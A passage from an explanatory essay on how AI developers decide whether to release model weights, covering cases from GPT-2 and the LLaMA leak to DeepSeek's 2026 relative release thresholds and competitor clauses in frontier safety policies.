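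Jack Clark was at OpenAI in 2019 and later joined Anthropic. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing the decision to an investor's problem of being right about what will happen but badly wrong about when.

The cost of repeating the work has fallen sharply since then. Willison also quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, who estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 and that by January 2026 he could train a slightly better model for about $73. The cost therefore fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. At the same rate, a model that costs $100 million to reproduce today would cost about $1 million in five years. One small model is weak evidence for such a forecast, but the cost will very likely fall, so expense can delay rediscovery without preventing it.

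### Image generators in 2022

OpenAI also released DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in stages. This time each stage let more people use the service, and OpenAI kept the weights throughout. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company started with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in the spring and was soon adding a thousand people a week. On 20 July it began inviting a million more people and selling credits (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). By the end of September anyone could sign up, and 1.5 million users were making more than two million images a day.

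OpenAI wanted to learn how people misused the system before giving more people access. It described filters that blocked violent, adult and political images, and monitoring by both software and people. OpenAI could improve these safeguards while the system was in use because every request passed through its own computers.

Google was more restrictive with Imagen, a rival system that it announced on 23 May. It released neither the code nor a public demonstration, as 9to5Google (2022) reported. Google Research's *Imagen* gives possible misuse as one reason and the training data as another, because some of the data came from a collection known to contain pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google had also found that the model tended to produce people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when depicting professions.

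Both companies had published papers on their methods. Google even reported that enlarging the language model, which interpreted the description, improved the pictures more than enlarging the image model did.

On 22 August 2022, Stability AI, a young company, publicly released the weights of an image generator, Stable Diffusion. PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022) reproduces the chief executive's announcement from that day. The company had already given the weights to researchers, according to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) describes the model as similar to DALL·E, with the crucial difference that "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home.

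Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 91 days after Google announced Imagen. OpenAI and Google had separately decided to withhold their models, and Stability AI had made no promise to either company. This was another rediscovery, by people working from their own published research. Two of the lead developers had worked on latent diffusion, an earlier image-generation method. It was one of the methods Google had tested Imagen against, so Google knew that others were working on the problem.

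Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* says that the software included a filter for unwanted images that users could readily adjust. The licence made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. Unlike OpenAI, which could refuse to generate an image, Stability AI could only ask users not to make it.

OpenAI dropped DALL·E 2's waiting list about five weeks later but did not publish the model's weights. It attributed the change to better safety systems. Competition may have sped up the decision, though the timing alone cannot prove that.

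### The LLaMA leak

Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to share weights without publishing them. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers under a non-commercial licence. It considered applications one by one, and said this was to prevent misuse. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then people were sharing them widely.

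The LLaMA leak was a consequence of how Meta gave access. DALL·E 2 users received only pictures, but approved LLaMA researchers received the entire model, and any one of them could pass it on. If a developer sends weights to 1,000 people, keeping the chance of a leak to 10 per cent requires each person to have no more than about a 1 in 9,500 chance of leaking them. OpenAI had also let outsiders study the full GPT-2 in 2019, but it limited access to a few partner organisations bound by agreements.

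In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most commercial uses. The leak may have made the company less reluctant, since it had already lost control of the first version. But Meta also stood to benefit commercially if programmers built on its models.

Terms of use have offered weak protection once model weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

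### Mythos Preview and Kimi K3

In 2026, Anthropic withheld ordinary access to Claude Mythos Preview as well as its weights, because the model was good at finding flaws in software. Selected organisations could use it, which gave them a head start in repairing their own software, as in a security embargo. But Anthropic set the terms alone, and no rival had promised to do the same. None of the five endings is publicly known to have happened to the model's weights.

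In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its own model, Kimi K3. The release made a capable model permanently available to the public, though it did not give anyone Anthropic's weights. At the time, Anthropic and other American developers were keeping their strongest models closed.

There is no public record that OpenAI, Google, Stability AI, Meta, Anthropic and Moonshot made a binding pact to withhold weights. Stability AI and Moonshot were competing when they released their models and broke no promise, so they were defectors only in a loose sense.

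The developers did not share a weaker set of rules either. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model's weights. One company could judge a model too dangerous to release while another published a similar one with hardly any evaluation. Outsiders also could not verify whether a company followed its own safety policy. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, which published its most advanced models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own framework. This would hinder any future pact, because a developer that cannot check the others has less reason to trust them.

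| Model | Who withheld what | How long | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI withheld the full weights, code and data | 264 days | Lifting, after an outside replication |
| DALL·E 2 | OpenAI kept the weights and limited access | Access opened within about six months; weights stayed closed | Rediscovery of similar abilities |
| Imagen | Google kept the weights, code and any public demonstration | A rival published 91 days later; weights stayed closed | Rediscovery of similar abilities |
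| LLaMA | Meta kept the weights from all but approved researchers | About a week | Leak |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic kept the weights and limited access | Weights still closed | None known |

Kimi K3 is missing from the table because Moonshot chose to publish its weights.

### How far behind the open models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

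Epoch's figure measures the lag in general ability. Researchers estimate this kind of lag by combining many tests into one score and counting the months between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. The British figure covers only two models and one kind of work, but it is more relevant to the danger that worried Anthropic. Neither figure predicts how long open models will take to match a particular new model, especially one that is an unusually large advance.

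The gap seems to have narrowed. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The comparison is rough because that estimate is a range across separate tasks, not a single overall lag.

Measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones can understate the gap. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after release, the measured lag is four months but the real one is seven. Developers may also concentrate on the abilities that popular tests measure and neglect others.

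The open lag depends on what developers choose to release as well as what they can build. It would grow if every developer near the frontier kept its best models closed, even if none became less capable. Alibaba took a small step in that direction by offering its strongest Qwen 3.6 model only as a service.

Four to seven months is enough time to do useful work on software flaws. The DNS embargo lasted 99 days. The processor embargo lasted 216 days, slightly more than seven months, though many customers still had to install the repairs afterwards. The success of a restricted release meant to protect everyone who uses vulnerable software depends on how quickly they update.

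### Weights compared with a number and a virus

| | Neutrons per fission, 1939 | H5N1 details, 2012 | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One number | Some mutations and laboratory methods | Gigabytes, or a terabyte and more for the largest models |
| What reproduction takes | Radium, beryllium, a good detector and ingenuity | Skilled virologists and a secure laboratory | About $50,000 of computing for GPT-2 in 2019; far more for a leading model |
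| Who had it | Groups in New York and Paris | Two groups, and several dozen readers | More than five groups for GPT-2; a few companies for leading models |
| How someone could steal it | Read it or hear it | Copy a manuscript | Copy a large file from guarded computers |
| Whether using it teaches rivals | No | No | Yes, if they can collect the model's answers |

The size of a large model's weights gives their owner some protection that the physicists lacked. Fermi could have passed on the neutron number in conversation. Stable Diffusion, at a few gigabytes, fits on a cheap memory stick, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A thief would need a little over two hours to copy it over a gigabit-per-second connection. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take more than nine days, and someone might notice.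 An insider who can carry out a disk avoids this limit.

Only a few companies can afford to train a model near the frontier, whereas two students could reproduce GPT-2 with donated computing time. Collective withholding should be easier now than in 2019 because there are fewer people to persuade. But these companies may soon rediscover each other's advances, as the two proofs of Valiant's conjecture suggest.

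Rivals can also learn from a model without seeing its weights through distillation, which means sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples, then trained the smallest LLaMA model on them to make Alpaca. The project cost less than $600, and Alpaca behaved much more like the OpenAI model than LLaMA had. It still fell well short of the OpenAI model in knowledge, since 52,000 answers contain only a tiny part of what a large model has learned.

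Because of distillation, selling access to a model partly discloses it. A company can watch for customers who ask suspiciously many questions, but it can't stop answering questions without giving up the business. Restricting a model to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, removes most of this danger for as long as the restriction lasts.

### Who gains by publishing

Joliot needed to publish partly because an unpublished discovery would not help him raise money. AI developers can sell access to a model without releasing its weights, as OpenAI was doing in July 2022, when it charged $15 for 115 DALL·E credits. OpenAI also got recognition, because it had shown the public what the model could do and published a paper on how it worked.

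A company that makes its money by selling access to a model has a further reason to withhold the weights, since anyone who can download them has less need to pay. A challenger with few customers may gain more by publishing, because programmers may then try its model, improve it and build products around it. Stability AI gained a large following this way and later announced $101 million in funding. It also offered a paid service while publishing weights.

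The earlier model of holders with something to gain can describe these positions. *H* is again the payoff when everyone withholds, *F* the payoff from publishing now and *S* the payoff from being scooped. The numbers here are invented:

| Holder | *H* | *F* | *S* | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist who needs to publish | 10 | 7 | 0 | Withhold if more than 70 per cent sure of the others |
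| Company with many paying customers | 12 | 5 | 6 | Withhold, whatever the others do |
| Challenger with few customers | 2 | 6 | 1 | Publish, whatever the others do |

The established company does not need a pact to keep its model private. Even if a rival publishes, the company keeps some of its customers and gets 6, compared with 5 for giving its model away. The challenger gets 6 by publishing and at most 2 by staying silent, so no assurance about the others' behaviour will stop it. Szilard's promise that other laboratories were cooperating would not have changed either company's decision.

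Holders can move from one row to another. A challenger that wins enough customers may start keeping its best models closed, which would fit Alibaba's decision. An established company can also release some models and withhold others, as OpenAI did when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b but kept selling access to stronger models. Companies acting on commercial motives therefore withhold only the models they expect to earn more from by keeping closed, and these are not necessarily the dangerous ones.

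### Precedent or added risk

People who think 1939 is a useful precedent for AI emphasize researchers' habits most. Szilard began asking for secrecy before anyone knew whether a chain reaction was possible, and he had no custom to appeal to. Leahy came to accept a version of this reasoning in 2019. He still thought most of his original arguments for releasing GPT-2 were right, but he wanted researchers to be used to waiting when a colleague raised a safety concern. OpenAI had also presented its decision to withhold the full model as practice for harder cases.

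Others judge each release by how much risk it adds to what people can already do. Gokaslan and colleagues reasoned this way when they argued that anyone determined to misuse GPT-2 could reproduce it. OpenAI used the same reasoning in May 2019, while it was trying to set a precedent. It said it was releasing the 355-million-parameter version partly because many others could already train something similar.

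The added-risk test guards against a weakness of the first approach, which can justify withholding almost anything. If a developer withholds a model and nothing bad happens when it comes out, people may take the next warning less seriously. Many commentators dismissed the GPT-2 decision as a publicity stunt even before the full release. But the concern had some basis. In one study that OpenAI cited, 72 per cent of a group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had chosen the GPT-2 samples.

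Özcan and colleagues propose something between the two, in which developers would release weights in tiers, with more openness for models they have shown to be safe. No one would publish a powerful model without credible evidence that its risks can be reduced. The tiers would restrain a challenger like Moonshot only if it agreed to them or a government imposed them.

The added-risk test also has a weakness, because its result depends on the starting point, and each release moves that point. OpenAI's partners at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had released in May, scored 6.07. The 774-million-parameter model, which it released next, scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase, of 0.19, as a reason to release the full model. If it had not released the middle model, the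 increase would have been measured from the May release and would have been 0.84, more than four times as large.

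## Release policies that depend on what rivals do

The added-risk test requires a developer to track what its rivals have released. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, made relative thresholds part of its release policy. These thresholds compare a model with what others have built or released instead of with a fixed level of danger. Another company's models can therefore change which checks a DeepSeek model has to pass, even if neither company has promised the other anything.

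DeepSeek did not announce that it would close any particular model, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). It wrote that the question is rarely whether to release a model, but through which channel and under what conditions.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek tests each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down the model. It grades each area separately and ignores the model's overall ranking, as 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*. It compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and the world's leading closed models.

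| Level | The model's ability in one risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply strict safeguards and get approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Show in a red-line analysis that there is a margin of safety, record it internally and get the committee's approval |

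The red line is the level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The margin of safety is the difference between that level and the risk that remains after the company applies its safeguards.

程 (2026) gives the fullest account of the policy in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. At L2, DeepSeek must favour safeguards that still work after release, and must consider releasing the model in stages. It must also test the model as a downloader could run it, with the service's protective filters switched off. 赵 says this test is required for every model whose weights DeepSeek plans to publish, which would include those at L1.

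Accounts also differ on how strict L3 is. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes the policy's rule that a release "may" be stopped unless the analysis finds a margin. Chinese reports, including IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, describe a rule that DeepSeek must not publish the weights without the margin. The stricter version is probably right, since the Chinese accounts agree on it.

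DeepSeek decides whether to release a model's weights separately from whether to offer the model through its own website and API. Inc. Russia points out that DeepSeek could therefore withhold the weights and still sell access. Customers who need to keep confidential data on their own computers would then have to use another developer's open-weight model.

### How a level changes when the model does not

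Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 for cyberattack capability and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek candidate that scores 70 is at L2. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, the candidate drops to L1. It is as capable as before, but DeepSeek no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval to release it.

If the best closed model improves to 90 instead, nothing happens to the candidate at 70, which is still between the two reference models. But a stronger candidate at 85 falls from L3 to L2:

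| Situation | Best open | Best closed | Candidate at 70 | Candidate at 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 80 | L2 | L3 |
| A rival publishes weights at 75 | 75 | 80 | L1 | L3 |
| The best closed model improves to 90 | 60 | 90 | L2 | L2 |
| Both | 75 | 90 | L1 | L2 |

The rival that publishes at 75 is a defector in a loose sense, and its release relaxes the rule for everyone who uses the same thresholds. A release like Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do this. When the closed model improves, the rule relaxes without any defector. The closed model's developer may have kept the weights fully secure and still made it easier for DeepSeek to publish a model that would have been at the frontier a few months earlier. L3 is therefore partly a waiting period, and its length depends on how fast the closed developers progress.

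The rule limits the damage because a model released at L1 is weaker than one people can already download, and so cannot raise the open reference score. If every developer followed DeepSeek's rule, that score could rise only when somebody released a model at L2 or L3, after the extra checks. The danger comes mainly from developers with no such rule and from committees that make mistakes.

Testing errors can also put a model at the wrong level. Suppose the candidate's true score is 77 and the best open model's is 75, and each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The candidate belongs at L2, but about 32 per cent of the time it will score below the open model and DeepSeek will place it at L1. The choice of tests could have a similar effect, because a company that wanted to release a model could favour tests on which an existing open model does well.

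Because DeepSeek grades each area separately, a rival's caution can also keep the rule strict. Alibaba and Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber ability, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. If such a model is open-weight and leads in general ability but not in cyberattacks, DeepSeek's cyber threshold does not change. It is unclear how well the limits on these models would survive further training by users.

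### What the red lines add

Moving to a different level changes the checks DeepSeek must make but does not guarantee a release. If the company judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead, and can pause the release, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The fixed limit is weakest after a rival has published a dangerous model. In the example, suppose that any model scoring above 78 would cross the cyber red line whatever safeguards DeepSeek used. The candidate at 85 would then stay unreleased after the closed model improved, because L2 also requires a red-line analysis. If a rival published weights at 88, the candidate would drop to L1. DeepSeek would still have to assess it and could still refuse to release it, but would no longer have to work out how far it was from the red line.

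The red lines may not be entirely fixed either. DeepSeek bases them mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, and experts may become more tolerant of an ability once it is common.

程 also reports that DeepSeek will record each model's cumulative contribution to risk and its marginal contribution, which is what the model adds to the risk from models already available. If DeepSeek relies on the marginal figure, a rival's release will lower both the estimated risk and the level, and the red line will seem further away. Recording the cumulative contribution should help prevent a series of small steps, like OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, from hiding the total risk. The policy's effect depends largely on which figure the committee gives more weight.

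### Competitor clauses in other frameworks

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies for their most advanced models in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). None of the twelve was Chinese. Several of the American policies have included conditions about competitors, though these mostly concern safeguards or training:

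| Developer | Condition involving rivals | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Google DeepMind may not adopt all of its own |
| Meta (February 2025) | Other tools already make the same catastrophe possible | Meta's model may not count as "uniquely" enabling it, which was the test for stopping development |
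| Anthropic (February 2026) | Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor | Anthropic no longer promises to pause development |

OpenAI's clause had the most detailed limits. Before reducing its safeguards, OpenAI had to confirm what the rival had done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

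Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. But the company also had a general commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. It dropped that commitment in the version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026.

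The change removed a duty to pause, but Anthropic can still choose to pause. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had delayed the main stage of training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic did not make the delay conditional on other companies doing the same. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the abilities of later models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

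These rules differ from DeepSeek's in how easily a company can correct a mistake. A developer that has weakened the filters on its own service can restore them when a rival improves, and one that has resumed training can stop again, but a developer can't take back weights it has published. A condition about rivals is riskier in a rule on weights because a temporary lapse by one company can lead another to publish weights it can't recall.

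A relative threshold makes more sense for protecting weights from theft. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, requires protection only for models at least as capable as every open-weight model. A thief gains little by stealing something worse than what anyone can download. But publishing a weaker model can still add risk if it runs on cheaper hardware or is better at one dangerous task.

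### Should a promise depend on rivals?

If the weights of a model scoring 75 are already public, withholding a similar one that scores 70 may prevent very little harm. The developer that withholds it can still lose customers and influence. OpenAI said that pausing training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026 hurt its competitive position. A company that falls far enough behind may also have less say when governments or other developers write common rules.

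Conditional promises are also easier to make and keep. Anthropic made a stricter promise and later withdrew it, so other developers could not have relied on it indefinitely. DeepSeek, which remains committed to publishing weights, would probably have been much less willing to agree to withhold a model regardless of what others had released.

In an assurance problem, a conditional offer like the one American physicists made in 1939 can help form a pact. DeepSeek's policy keeps its thresholds strict if rivals hold back their weights, but it is not such an offer, because the company has not promised to withhold anything in return.

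The main objection is that each developer may end up lowering its safeguards in response to the least cautious one. Suppose five developers rate their safeguards at 8 out of 10 and one of them drops to 3. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the other four could drop to 4 and still be stricter than the rival, provided they met the other conditions. The requirement to stay stricter slows the decline, but it sets no minimum independent of the rival's choice.

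Relative thresholds can also make the unilateralist's curse worse. If several holders have tied their checks to the best open model, one holder who wrongly releases a model makes it easier for the others to release theirs. Even if each extra release adds little risk, the public may be left with many more dangerous models to defend against.

These arguments favour different rules for services and for model weights. A company can restore a service's safeguards but cannot recall weights it has released, so a policy that depends on what rivals do is easier to defend for a service.

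### Who could check the margin

DeepSeek's ethics committee oversees the policy. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee must have at least seven members, from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when necessary. Most of the people who judge the margin therefore work for the company that wants to release the model.

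Outsiders can check a level more easily than a margin. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can compare the model with others. To check the margin, they would need to know where DeepSeek drew the red line, how it estimated the remaining risk and how uncertain that estimate was. DeepSeek has promised to publish a model card with each release, including a summary of test results and its reasons for the decision, but it keeps its record of the margin internal. An outsider who found a mistake after publication would also be too late to stop the release.

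An independent evaluator with access before release could do better. DeepSeek had already commissioned Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published its assessment on 25 November. The same arrangement could cover the margin if DeepSeek shared its analysis and let the evaluator publish a disagreement, although DeepSeek would still choose the evaluator.

Such assessments have been rare in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Rivals that cannot see how DeepSeek applies its rule have little reason to worry less about its next release, even if its committee is careful.

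### The call for common limits

Developers could avoid some of these problems by agreeing on the same fixed limits. OpenAI wants common safety rules for the industry because more careful companies will otherwise lose to those that ignore the risks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to show reliable safeguards for one level of ability before moving to the next.

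This proposal concerns how capable a model may become, so it would also cover models whose weights nobody publishes. Under a fixed limit, a rival's release would not change what a developer had to prove. But developers would need a common measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their results are hard to compare. Perplexity also measures general ability, whereas DeepSeek's separate grades could reveal a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at cyberattacks.

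An agreement among competitors may also be illegal. UA.News reports that authorities could treat a joint slowdown as a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be legal. DeepSeek avoids this problem by setting its rule alone, but for the same reason the rule doesn't bind other companies.

Amodei thinks only a law can make every company comply. He proposes tests by government bodies or licensed auditors, independent experts working inside the companies, and a regulator that could block a dangerous release. Those experts could inspect a margin that a company now judges for itself. But a developer that withheld weights on a regulator's orders would no longer be acting voluntarily.
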